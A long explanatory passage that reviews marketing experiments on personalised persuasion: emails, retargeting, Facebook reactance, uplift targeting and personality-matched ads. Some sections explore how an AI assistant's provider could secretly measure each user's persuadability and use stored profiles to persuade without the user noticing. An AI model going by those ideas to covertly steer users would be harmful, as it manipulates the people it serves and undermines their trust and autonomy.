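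In the main experiment, with the test-preparation company, some subject lines included the recipient's name. The web appendix to *Personalization in Email Marketing* (2017) describes another experiment with 99,341 emails, some of which mentioned the recipient's employer in the text. In both experiments, the researchers counted opened emails, sales leads (people who showed enough interest for the seller to follow up) and cancelled subscriptions.

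| Share of emails sent | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient's name in subject line** | | |
| Opened | 9.05% | 10.80% |
| Became a sales lead | 0.39% | 0.51% |
| Unsubscribed | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| **Employer's name in the text** | | |
| Opened | 10.99% | 10.79% (no detectable difference) |
| Became a sales lead | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| Unsubscribed | 3.91% | 3.62% |

Adding recipients' names gave them no new information about the test-preparation course, but it increased sales leads by 31%, mostly because more people opened the email. The response after opening was also somewhat better. About 4.7% of openings led to a sales lead with the name, compared with 4.3% without it (0.39 divided by 9.05).

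In the employer experiment, recipients couldn't see the added words until they had opened the email, so the words could only affect what they did after that. Leads still doubled, though this meant only about 55 extra leads from nearly 50,000 emails. The emails went to work addresses, so recipients already knew that the company knew where they worked, and the added words gave them no new information about the product or the sender.

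Sahni and colleagues concluded that a personal detail makes people put more effort into reading the rest of the message. The test-preparation company offered some recipients a discount, and Chicago Booth reports that the discount increased leads only when the email was personalised. This fits that conclusion, because a discount can persuade only people who notice it. If personalisation worked simply because people like seeing their own names, it should help with or without a discount.

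A company needs almost no knowledge of the customer to produce this attention effect, because it can apply the same rule to everyone on its list. An assistant probably has less to gain from it, since someone who has just asked a question is likely to read the answer anyway. The effect matters more for messages that people can easily ignore, such as notifications or advertisements beside the conversation.

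Other evidence suggests that names can put people off. Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012) describes a study of more than 10 million email advertisements that a website sent to over 600,000 customers. Customers responded well when the email used information about products to personalise the offer, but badly when it greeted them personally. Those who did not know the firm well responded worse to the greeting.

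Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the conflict, because Sahni and colleagues found benefits even in campaigns to win new customers. The position of the name may matter, since a name in the subject line helps an email stand out in the inbox, while a greeting appears only after the recipient has opened it. The effect may also fade if people stop noticing their names once every company uses them. The two studies' results conflict on who benefits from a personal detail, and neither is a safe guide to how people will react in another setting.

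### Advertisements for a product already viewed

Retargeting means advertising to people who have already visited a company's website, after they have left it for other sites. Lambrecht and Tucker (2013), in *When Does Retargeting Work?*, describe how it works:

1. A shopper looks at a product on the company's website. The page loads an invisible image one pixel in size, which lets an advertising network record the visit. The network usually recognises the shopper later through a cookie, a small file stored in the browser.
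2. The shopper moves to another website that sells advertising space through the same network.
3. The network reads the cookie and shows an advertisement for the company. A generic version shows the brand, while a "dynamic" version shows the exact product the shopper viewed, often beside similar ones.
4. If the shopper later buys from the company's website, the network adds the purchase to its record.

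Comparing generic and dynamic advertisements aimed at the same people isolates the effect of tailoring the content. Lambrecht and Tucker made this comparison for a travel company over 21 days, using the records of 77,937 people who had looked at a specific hotel on its website. The generic advertisement showed a beach scene and the company's logo. The dynamic one showed a hotel the person had viewed and three others with a similar location and star rating. The version a person saw on a given day was random.

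In the researchers' main model, people who saw the dynamic advertisement were about a third as likely to buy that day as people who saw the generic one, after allowing for other advertisements they had seen.

This contradicts what companies selling retargeting reported at the time. One industry blog reported that personalised retargeted advertisements were six times as effective as ordinary banners. Such figures can overstate the advertisements' influence, because people who have already looked at a hotel are more likely to book one anyway. About 10% of the people in the hotel experiment bought something during the 21 days, compared with 2% of everyone who saw any of the company's advertisements.

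The American Marketing Association describes a later study in which retargeted advertisements caused 14.6% more users to return to a website within four weeks, with a third of the first week's effect coming on the first day. That result is about whether to advertise to these people at all, rather than what to show them. The hotel experiment shows that just because an advertiser knows which product interested someone doesn't mean the advertisement should display it.

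Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that the better advertisement depends on how far the shopper has got in deciding what to buy. Early on, people may want only a relaxing holiday, so a picture of a beach appeals to them. Later they compare particular hotels, perhaps looking for a large pool, and an advertisement showing specific hotels becomes useful. The researchers used visits to travel review sites such as TripAdvisor as a sign of this later stage.

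Once people had visited a review site, the dynamic advertisement no longer did worse than the generic one in a simple comparison of purchase rates. In the statistical models, its disadvantage shrank but did not disappear. The dynamic advertisement did better only when these people were also reading travel websites that day, and the estimates imply that it then made a purchase about twice as likely as the generic one did. On other days, the generic advertisement still did better.

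People chose when to visit a review site, so the experiment can't prove that a change in their goals caused the reversal. The researchers therefore ran a separate study with 162 online participants, who imagined either exploring ideas for a beach holiday or looking for a hotel in Hawaii with a very large pool. Participants then saw one of the two kinds of advertisement and rated how likely they were to book with the company on a scale from 1 to 7.

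| Imagined stage | Generic advertisement | Advertisement with specific hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring destinations | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Looking for a particular kind of hotel | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The ratings reversed as predicted, although imagined bookings are weaker evidence than real purchases. The field experiment measured real purchases, but its advertisements differed in design as well as relevance. The dynamic version squeezed four hotels into a standard layout, which may have made it less attractive than a single beach picture. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the shopper's stage matters, though neither is conclusive alone.

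The travel company had accurate data on which hotels these people had viewed. The tailoring failed because interest in one hotel didn't show whether a person was ready to choose between hotels. A fully accurate customer profile can still lead to the wrong message if it leaves out what the person is trying to do at that moment.

### Reactance and the feeling of control

Reactance is the urge to resist something that feels coercive, often by doing the opposite of what the other party wants. An advertisement can provoke it by seeming intrusive. In *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising and Privacy Controls*, Tucker (2013) studied reactance using an advertising experiment that was already running when Facebook changed its privacy settings.

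A charity that pays for girls in East Africa to attend secondary school advertised to American Facebook users. It targeted graduates of 20 colleges and fans of 19 celebrities and writers, and randomly varied the wording within each group. Fans of a celebrity saw either a general statement that "you know that strong women matter" or the same statement with "as a fan of" and the celebrity's name in front. Graduates saw a message about having had a good education, with or without the name of their college. The charity used the same data to target both versions, but only the version with the name made the targeting obvious.

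In late May 2010, after heavy criticism, Facebook simplified its privacy settings. Users could now manage them through one control instead of about 170 options, hide their friend lists, and block outside applications from their data with a single click. The change did not affect how advertisers could target people or personalise their messages.

Before the change, the personalised advertisements did slightly worse than the general ones. Afterwards, people were nearly twice as likely to click on them. Their average click rate per 100,000 views had been about 23, and it rose by about 24 more than the rate for general advertisements shown to the same groups. The rate for the general advertisements did not detectably change.

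Facebook did not choose at random who would get the new settings, so something else that happened in those weeks might explain the rise. The general advertisements rule out many such explanations. A change that made everyone keener on the charity, for example, should have helped both versions. Press coverage of Facebook's privacy problems is harder to rule out, because it could have put people off personalised advertisements in particular. When Tucker allowed for news stories and internet searches about it, the estimated rise fell from 24 clicks per 100,000 to about 17, but remained statistically significant.

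Tucker also considered whether people were clicking out of curiosity about how the charity had got their information. If so, clicks should have become less closely correlated with the number of people who went on to follow the charity's page, but the correlation barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96.

The experiment reached 1.2 million users but produced only 1,995 clicks. These came from 79 campaigns over five weeks, an average of less than one click a day per campaign, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

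Tucker ran further tests of whether reactance explained the result. Earlier research had found that people resist a personalised advertisement more when it mentions something unusual about them. Millions of Facebook users listed cooking as an interest, for example, but only about 6,000 listed the Korean dish kimchi. If reactance had been making the personalised advertisements less effective, the new settings should have helped most where the personal detail was rare, and they did. The improvement was also larger in groups whose members used privacy settings more.

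The third test was an online survey that measured reactance directly. Participants saw advertisements containing common or unusual facts they had supplied earlier, in situations where they did or did not feel in control of their information. Feeling in control reduced reactance to highly personal advertisements, in line with the Facebook results. Given all three tests, reactance is the best available explanation for the change on Facebook, although the new settings may also have increased trust in the company more generally.

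Reactance does not explain the hotel results, however. In their online study, Lambrecht and Tucker found that advertisements with specific hotels raised more privacy concerns than generic ones, with average scores of 4.2 and 3.7. But reactance was low for both, at 2.5 and 2.2, with no statistically significant difference. The main result, that the better advertisement depended on the stage of shopping, held after they allowed for privacy concerns and reactance.

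The difference may arise because people react against messages that reveal knowledge they did not expect the sender to have. A shopper who has just viewed a hotel on a travel website may not be surprised that the company knows this. Recipients of the emails that named their employer already knew that the sender had their work address, and they unsubscribed slightly less often. Facebook users had no such reason to expect an unfamiliar charity to mention their college or favourite celebrity. This would also explain why personal greetings did worst among customers who hardly knew the firm, although it fits less well with the success of names in emails to new customers.

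Giving Facebook users more say over who else could see their information improved their response to tailored advertisements, although advertisers continued to use the same data in the same way. Privacy controls can therefore make people more open to tailored persuasion, even if the controls do not limit it. An AI assistant's memory settings might have a similar effect, though users may rely on them to control information much more personal than the name of a college.

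The charity also used profile data to choose who saw its general advertisements, but the new privacy settings had no detectable effect on how people responded to them. These advertisements gave readers no obvious sign that the charity was using their information. An assistant that suddenly mentions an old conversation might meet resistance at first, particularly from users who had forgotten what they told it. But it can also use a stored profile to choose an argument without mentioning the profile, and users may then not notice that their information is being used to persuade them.

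## Telephone company offers: finding out who can be influenced

Phone companies often try to keep customers by sending offers to those who seem most likely to leave. Eva Ascarza, a marketing scholar at Harvard Business School, challenged this practice in *Retention Futility* (2018), using randomised experiments at two companies. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their accounts.

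Ascarza compared sending the offer to the customers most likely to leave with sending it to those whose behaviour it would change most. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, the second method reduced the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with the first. In some cases, sending the offer to the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

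Ascarza calculated these results from the experiments rather than running a separate campaign for each method. Each company had sent its offer to randomly chosen customers, so she could take the customers a method would have selected and compare those who received the offer with those who didn't. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* provides further evidence for this approach from two field experiments, in which campaigns were significantly more profitable when researchers ranked customers by how much money the offer would add, after its cost.

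### Risk and uplift

Uplift is a measure of responsiveness: the expected outcome with an offer minus the expected outcome without it, for people with the same record. In symbols,

uplift(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here x is the customer's record, Y(1) is the outcome if the customer gets the offer, and Y(0) is the outcome if they don't. Companies estimate uplift by making the offer to customers chosen at random, then comparing them with customers who have similar records but didn't get it.

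Suppose an offer cuts one customer's chance of leaving from 60% to 59%, and another's from 20% to 12%. Without the offer, the first customer is three times as likely to leave, but the offer reduces the second customer's chance of leaving by eight times as many percentage points. If the company sends 1,000 offers to each kind of customer, at $10 per offer, the results are as follows.

| | High-risk customers | Low-risk customers |
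|---|---|---|
| Would stay without the offer | 400 | 800 |
| Stay with the offer | 410 | 880 |
| Stay because of the offer | 10 | 80 |
| Cost per customer kept | $1,000 | $125 |

A company that counted everyone who stayed after getting the offer would conclude that the offer had kept 1,290 customers, when it had kept only 90. Companies make similar mistakes in practice. *Field Experiments in Marketing* (Simester, 2015) describes a study of every discount that the American pharmacy chain CVS offered in 2003. More than half lost money, because the extra sales did not make up for the lower prices. In a 13-week test, the researchers withheld promotions for 15 types of product in 400 stores, and found that CVS could raise its profits by more than $50 million.

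To target by uplift, a company first sends the offer to a random part of a pilot group and tracks who stays. An analyst then uses the results to estimate how the offer's effect varies with customers' records. Ascarza did this with a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each sort people into groups by their characteristics. The company can then rank its remaining customers by estimated uplift and send the offer to those at the top.

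### Offers that drive customers away

Uplift can also be negative. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes an experiment by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher with 65,000 mobile phone users in South America. The company contacted some of them to suggest a plan better suited to their usage. Of those it contacted, 10% left, compared with 6% of the others.

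The advice was tailored to each customer's usage and may have been good. Ascarza suggests that it made some people notice how much they were spending and prompted others to look at what competitors offered. Customers were most likely to leave if their usage varied a lot or was falling, or if they often exceeded their allowance. These customers might also seem most in need of a different plan.

Discounts can backfire too. Simester reports an experiment at a large car-servicing firm in which a $5 coupon reduced demand among customers who had previously paid full price. In another experiment at a catalogue retailer, deep discounts increased later purchases by new customers but had negative long-term effects on existing ones, who brought their purchases forward and became more sensitive to price. The retailer would have missed these long-term effects if it had measured only immediate sales.

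### When risk is a useful guide

Customers who are likely to leave are sometimes worth targeting. Rodrigo Belo, of the Rotterdam School of Management, worked with a telecommunications company on a trial that randomly selected some of these customers for a phone call. Putting them on the call list reduced their churn rate by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. Listing their friends as well reduced it by another 1.3 points. The trial doesn't show whether calling other customers would have helped more.

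*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examines the same choice in public policy. Helping the people at highest risk usually did better than choosing recipients at random. Choosing people by treatment effect could do much better still, but only with more accurate estimates than are usually available. Risk is easier to predict than treatment effect because ordinary records are enough to estimate it.

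Even so, targeting by risk can do worse than choosing at random. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed reminders to students at the City University of New York to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 students received a series of texts and emails, which raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then calculated how much of this gain the university could have achieved by reminding only half of the students, chosen in different ways.

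| Students chosen for reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Random half | Half |
| Half with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | About 68% |
| Half with the largest effects, as estimated by a simpler model | About 75% |

A causal forest is a random forest built to find groups whose treatment effects differ. The simpler model first predicted how likely each student was to apply without a reminder, then assumed that the reminder multiplied everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If it multiplies the odds by 1.5, a 5% chance of applying rises to 7.3%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 95% chance to 96.6%. Under this assumption, the reminder has its largest effect on students whose chance of applying is near 50%.

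Targeting people in the middle suits a mild reminder, which may be enough for a student who has nearly decided to apply but not for one who has dropped out. Students who were no longer enrolled did respond less. A stronger intervention might work best on different people, so Athey and colleagues' result doesn't justify always targeting the middle.

### 140 campaigns and the same customers

An uplift estimate applies to everyone with the same record, but two such people may respond differently. One phone customer may take up every offer of free credit while another, who makes just as many calls, deletes the texts unread. A single experiment can't reveal this difference, because each customer either gets the offer or doesn't. A company that runs many experiments on the same customers can compare how each person behaves with and without a text.

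*Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) uses data of this kind from a phone company in the Middle East. The company sent promotional texts to about 580,000 prepaid customers in 140 campaigns over 96 weeks. Most campaigns ran in many different weeks. Each campaign had an eligibility rule, such as not having topped up in the past seven days. On average, the company sent the text to a random 79% of eligible customers and held out the rest. The average customer was in 28 of these experiments, which works out at about 22 with a text and six without.

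The researchers measured how much money customers added to their accounts in the 30 days after each experiment, compared with the 30 days before. They knew how much customers used their phones and which texts they had received, but had no demographic data. Their model splits the effect of a text on customer i in experiment j into five parts:

τᵢⱼ = τ̄ + campaignⱼ + weekⱼ + observedᵢⱼ + uᵢ

- τ̄ is the average effect of a text.
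- The campaign term is how much better or worse that campaign works than average.
- The week term covers anything that affects all customers at the same time, such as a holiday.
- The observed term depends on the customer's recent phone use and on how many texts they have received, and when.
- uᵢ is the customer's latent responsiveness, a lasting tendency to respond more or less than other people with the same record.

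Like the models used for grocery coupons, this is a hierarchical Bayesian model that pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. The coupon models estimated reactions to prices that shops had set for their own reasons, but here the company chose at random who got each text.

Heavy phone users responded worst, with clearly negative estimated effects, probably because they used promotional credit in place of money they would have spent anyway. Customers who had hardly used their phones in the past month responded positively. This fits Winer's suggestion that the heaviest buyers may not be the best targets for promotions. But most of the differences in how customers responded had no visible connection with their records. The table shows how much each part of the model contributed to the spread of estimated effects, and to the gain from using those estimates to choose who gets a text.

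| Source of difference | Share of spread in effects | Share of targeting gain |
|---|---|---|
| Latent responsiveness | 60.8% | About 83% |
| Phone use and earlier texts | 29.9% | About 5% |
| Campaign | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Week | 3.7% | 2.2% |

Ebbes and colleagues round the first figure to "roughly two-thirds". They calculated each part's share of the gain by adding the parts of the model in every possible order and averaging the improvement from each. With a different measure of targeting success, latent responsiveness accounted for about 78% of the gain, so "about 80%" is a fair summary of both results.

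The 60.8% may be too high. Each customer had only about six text-free experiments, so the estimates of uᵢ are uncertain, and the researchers acknowledge that this uncertainty can add to the spread. The targeting shares are less prone to this problem because they come from data the researchers kept out of the model. Random errors in the estimates would make the targeting worse and so reduce the gain.

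### What the company could gain

To test the model's usefulness, Ebbes and colleagues set aside one experiment for each customer who had been in at least six. They calculated what would have happened if the company had texted only customers for whom the model predicted a positive effect. Average top-ups would have been $92.61, 1.1% more than the $91.60 under the company's own policy, and the company would have texted about half of eligible customers instead of 80%. Texting the same number of people at random would have yielded $91.77, so most of the gain would have come from choosing whom to text rather than from sending fewer texts.

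These figures are revenue, not profit. The researchers didn't know how much free credit each campaign gave away, so they couldn't count what the company would save by making fewer offers.

Gains depended heavily on the campaign's purpose. They averaged 3.9% in campaigns to reactivate dormant customers and 2.5% in those promoting additional services, but almost zero in mainly informational campaigns. They also varied with the size of the holdout group.

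| Campaigns | Average share of eligible customers texted | Change in revenue from using the model |
|---|---|---|
| 47 with the largest holdout groups | 75% | +10.8% |
| 46 with medium-sized holdout groups | 80% | +2.1% |
| 47 with the smallest holdout groups | 82% | −2.6% |

Ebbes and colleagues argue that larger holdout groups give the model more information about who responds. That is plausible, but the holdout groups range only from about 18% to 25% of customers, and the model combines evidence from all campaigns. Other differences between the campaigns, or chance, may explain part of the pattern, so the 10.8% figure is a weak basis for expecting gains of that size elsewhere.

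The model was also much better at ranking customers than at predicting how strongly they would respond. The researchers checked this with a calibration slope, which compares predicted differences in effect with actual ones. A slope of 1 means the predictions are the right size on average, and 0 means they are uninformative. The slope was 0.12, so customers whose predicted effects differed by $10 would actually differ by about $1.20 on average. In the student-aid study, the slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79. Part of this gap may come from the method. Ebbes and colleagues ran the check on many random draws from the model's range of plausible estimates, and the scatter in those draws lowers the slope.

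The model can help a company decide whom to text, but it also cannot show which message suits which person. In the model, a customer's latent responsiveness adds the same amount to the effect of every campaign. If one campaign works better than another for one customer, the model therefore predicts that it works better for everyone eligible for both in the same week. Rust and Verhoef found that customers who respond to one type of marketing may ignore another, so a single number per customer probably misses important differences. To capture them, the model would need a separate measure of each customer's response to each kind of message, and many more experiments to estimate it.

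### Fatigue from repeated contact

The more texts customers had received, the less they responded to the next one. Ebbes and colleagues counted past texts in a running total, in which each text's weight fell by a quarter every week. A text from four weeks ago counted for about a third as much as a new one, and one from eight weeks ago for a tenth. After the texts stopped, responsiveness took more than eight weeks to approach its original level.

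This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial that randomly assigned people to receive many or few texts. The company randomly chose which eligible customers received a text, but customers' own behaviour determined how often they were eligible. People who received many texts may therefore have differed from those who received few, although the model accounts for phone use and lasting differences between customers.

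If fatigue is real, the cost of a text includes its effect on later ones. A text that brings in an extra 50 cents today loses money overall if it makes the next two texts each bring in 30 cents less. The revenue calculations for the phone company leave this out, so they may understate the benefit of texting fewer people. Fatigue also means that the experiments used to measure a customer's responsiveness can reduce it.

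### Why small effects need millions of people

Companies find it hard to measure even the average effect of an advertisement. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of people. They measured return on investment, which is a campaign's profit as a percentage of its cost. The typical range of uncertainty was over 100 percentage points wide, so an estimated return of 25% could be consistent with either a heavy loss or a large profit.

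An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains the problem with typical figures from the retailers' experiments. A campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person. But sales vary widely from person to person, with an average of $7 and a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

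The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the effect to this variation:

t = √(N/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

N is the number of people in each of two equal groups, one of which sees the advertisement. Lewis and Rao count the effect as detected if t is above 1.65. With a million people in each group, the expected value of t is about 3.3, so an experiment would nearly always detect the effect. With 100,000 in each group, the expected value is about 1.04, and the experiment would miss the effect of this profitable campaign 74% of the time.

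Differences in responsiveness are even harder to measure. Suppose a company divides its customers into two equal segments to test whether the advertisement works better on one of them. Each segment has only half of the people, and the company must subtract one uncertain estimate from the other, so the margin of error is twice as large as for the average effect. If the difference between segments is as large as the average effect, the company needs four times as many people to detect it as reliably, or 8 million in this example. If the difference is half as large, the company needs 32 million.

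The phone company's data were better suited to the task, because mobile spending is steadier than online shopping and each customer took part in many experiments. The researchers fitted their model to about 16 million observations, but its predictions for individual customers were still rough.

Records from ordinary campaigns can't replace experiments, however many there are. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra sale. It breaks even if it persuades one in 6,000 people who see it. If those people were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than people who don't see it, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect the company is trying to measure, and statistical adjustment would have to remove it almost perfectly.

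### What an assistant's provider would need

To measure users' responsiveness in this way, the provider of an AI assistant would need to repeatedly vary at random what the assistant tells each user, and record the outcome each time. Suppose it wanted to know whether a user is swayed more by expert opinion or by other customers' experiences. Each time the user asked for help with a purchase, the software would choose one of these kinds of argument at random and record what the user bought. After enough purchases, the provider could compare the results for that user, and use other users' results to make the estimate more reliable.

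The assistant has to choose its argument at random at least some of the time. If it always uses expert opinion with people whose profile describes them as analytical, the provider never sees how they would have responded to other customers' experiences. The profile could then stay wrong no matter how many sales the assistant makes. The phone company faced a similar trade-off, because it couldn't influence the customers it held out that week.

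The provider of an AI assistant would also find it harder to leave a comparison group without any message, because users who ask a question expect a reply. It would have to give that group a neutral answer that leaves out the persuasive element. The two answers would have to be alike in other ways, or the provider might mistake the effect of a clearer explanation for that of an argument.

Regular users may have far more than 28 conversations with an assistant in two years, but few of these will involve similar decisions. The phone company could test the same customer repeatedly because people keep topping up their accounts. Someone who asks which camera to buy may not need another for years, and their response to an argument about cameras may reveal little about how to influence their choice of pension or their vote. Providers can partly make up for this by combining evidence across users,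 for example by training reward models to predict which replies persuade people in general. That would help them find arguments that work on most people, but it would not show how a particular user differs from others.

The provider also often cannot see the outcome. A user may thank the assistant for its advice and then ignore it, or buy the recommended product in a shop a week later. Tracking in chatbot advertising records some purchases, but changes of opinion leave no such record unless the provider asks about them. The provider could measure clicks or expressions of agreement instead, but the argument users agree with most in conversation may not be the one that most changes what they do afterwards.

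A provider that overcame these difficulties might need little personal information. Ebbes and colleagues suggest that once a company has used experiments to estimate how responsive customers are, it can rely less on detailed records of their behaviour, which would be better for privacy. But the provider of an assistant could end up with a score for how easily each person is influenced, stored separately from the facts in the assistant's memory. Correcting or deleting those facts might not change the score.

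## Personality-matched advertisements and political microtargeting

Few senders can run repeated experiments on the same customers to learn who responds to which messages. It is easier to infer people's personalities from existing data, then give each group a message meant to suit it. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tried this with three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. People who believe that psychological profiles give companies power over their users often cite these campaigns as proof.

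### From likes to personality segments

Facebook let advertisers select users by interests, such as the pages they had liked, but not by personality. To find out which likes went with which traits, Matz and colleagues used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests between 2007 and 2012. Many of its users also gave it access to their Facebook profiles, so the researchers could calculate the average trait scores of the users who liked each page. For each trait they wanted to target, they considered only pages that at least 400 of these users had liked and that had unremarkable averages on the other traits. They then picked the pages with the highest and lowest averages on the target trait.

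The campaigns used two traits, extraversion and openness to experience. Extraversion is how much somebody seeks company and excitement, and openness is a preference for novelty over convention. The researchers treated liking "Making People Laugh" as a sign of high extraversion and liking "Stargate" as a sign of low extraversion. For openness, the likes included "Philosophy" at the high end and "Farm Town" at the low end. The researchers entered each list of likes into Facebook's advertising software, which aimed the advertisements at people who had liked at least one item on the list. They never saw any individual's profile.

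Such segments are rough. In the extraversion campaign, the pages used to target extraverts had an average score 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, but the pages for introverts were only 0.20 below it. If scores within a segment follow a bell curve with the same spread as scores across all users, about 42% of the "introverts" were more extraverted than the average myPersonality user. Matz and colleagues therefore regard their results as a conservative estimate of what fuller profiles could achieve. They also acknowledge comparing extreme groups, so matching may have less effect on people in the middle of the scale.

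### The three campaigns

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40 for seven days. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts. The Psychologist gives "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are" as an extravert tagline and "Beauty doesn't have to shout" as an introvert one. Both kinds of advertisement ran in both the extravert and introvert segments.

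| Segment | Advertisement | Women reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverted | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverted | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | Extraverted | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverted | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |

Women in the matched groups were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women in the mismatched groups (margin of error 1.25 to 1.90), which is the source of the often-quoted "50% more purchases". The matched groups made 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women and the mismatched groups 9.8, a difference of one purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. A difference this small can still matter to an advertiser, because each purchase cost the retailer about £8 in advertising when the advertisement matched, compared with £10.41 or £15.93 when it didn't.

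Matching had no effect on clicks, however. The whole difference arose after the click, with 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks on matched advertisements and 3.0 on mismatched ones. Matched advertisements may have made women readier to buy once they reached the shop's website, or they may have reached more women who were going to buy anyway.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app to Americans for twelve days, with one advertisement for people high in openness and another for people low in it. It reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installations. People were 1.38 times as likely to click on a matching advertisement and 1.31 times as likely to install the app after seeing one. But the extra installations came only from people low in openness, of whom 0.96% installed the app after the conventional advertisement meant for them and 0.41% after the other. People high in openness also installed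 the app slightly more often after the conventional advertisement (0.54% against 0.48%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

The third campaign, for a mobile puzzle game, had only one segment. Fans of similar games were somewhat introverted on average, so the researchers replaced the company's standard text, which promised "intense action", with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The share of people reached who installed the game rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. It is hard to tell from this comparison whether the rise came from matching or from better writing, because the new text might have worked just as well on extraverts. Matz and colleagues report further evidence that general appeal does not explain the whole effect.

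### Matching compared with the better advertisement

The 54% and 31% figures compare matched advertisements with mismatched ones. A company without personality data would instead run whichever advertisement did best overall, which is the benchmark in the formula for the gain from tailoring. The published counts from the first two campaigns are enough to compare matched advertisements with that benchmark, with each segment weighted equally.

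| Per 100,000 people reached | Worse advertisement for everyone | Better advertisement for everyone | Matching advertisement for each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 11.3 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| Crossword app, installations | 446 | 746 | 717 |

For the beauty retailer, the gain from matching shrinks from 54% to 11%. Introverts get the introverted advertisement either way, so the remaining gain comes from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after the extraverted advertisement and 90 after the introverted one. On a simple comparison of the counts, that difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The retailer would have needed about 2.25 million women for each kind of advertisement to detect a difference of this size reliably.

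For the crossword app, matching did 4% worse on installations than showing everyone the conventional advertisement. It beat the better single advertisement by about 14% on clicks, but the app's makers presumably cared more about installations.

Choosing the better advertisement over the worse one raised purchases by 21% and installations by 67%, without any personality data. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the better advertisement was identified from the campaign results. Still, in both campaigns, choosing the better of the two advertisements for everyone affected purchases or installations more than matching advertisements to personality did.

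### Who saw each advertisement

All these figures assume that, within each segment, the people who saw one advertisement were like those who saw the other. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson challenged that assumption in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018). The original researchers had chosen the segments, but Facebook's delivery system determined which members saw which advertisement, and it did not assign them at random.

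Whenever a user is about to see an advertisement, the system runs an auction among all those aimed at that user, as Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. The winner depends on how much each advertiser will pay and on a prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. Two advertisements with the same intended audience can therefore reach different people, a problem researchers call divergent delivery.

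An invented example shows how it could create a false matching effect. Suppose that only keen beauty shoppers ever buy, and that 500 in every 100,000 of them do so whichever advertisement they see. Personality then makes no difference to how well an advertisement works. But suppose also that the delivery system has noticed that introverted shoppers tend to click on quiet advertisements and extraverted shoppers on lively ones. It shows the matching advertisements to slightly more of the keen shoppers in each segment:

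| | Keen shoppers among viewers | Purchases per 100,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching advertisement | 3% | 0.03 × 500 = 15 |
| Mismatched advertisement | 2% | 0.02 × 500 = 10 |

The matching advertisement appears to sell 50% more, about the same increase as in the beauty campaign, although the only real difference is a shift of one percentage point in who saw it. When so few people buy, a small change in the audience can look like a large effect of the message.

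Matz and colleagues replied in the same journal that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They had some evidence for this, since the results of the first two campaigns held when they allowed for age and, in the second campaign, also for gender. The pattern in the beauty campaign is also harder to explain by optimisation. If the system had found better customers for only one kind of advertisement, that kind would have sold more in both segments. Instead, each kind sold more in the segment it was designed for, so the system would have had to find better customers for the introverted advertisements among introverts and for the extraverted ones among extraverts.

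But a system that makes a separate prediction for each person and advertisement could do this, and controlling for age and gender would not rule it out. Braun and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that delivery depends mostly on information that platforms never show advertisers. Two audiences can have the same ages and the same share of women but differ in how much they like shopping. Facebook gave Matz and colleagues only totals for each group, so they could not check whether this had happened.

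### Evidence of divergent delivery

Braun and Schwartz encountered the problem in 2018, when they tested recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit using Facebook's experiment tool. All 14 advertisements targeted people aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw advertisements for a job in the domestic violence unit, but 47.4% for patrol officer jobs. The gap was wider between two notices for local charities. Women were 57.0% of the audience for one about school attendance, illustrated with children in a classroom, and 50.8% for one about a police sports league.

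These imbalances are modest, and a single experiment can't show how common they are. Burtch and colleagues examined nearly all the information that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to choose audiences. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time, so they had access to data that outsiders lack. For each test, they compared the viewers of different advertisements on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age and number of friends, and on 72 numbers that summarise what Meta knows about a user's likely interests. They did the same check on tests in which Meta used a holdout group.

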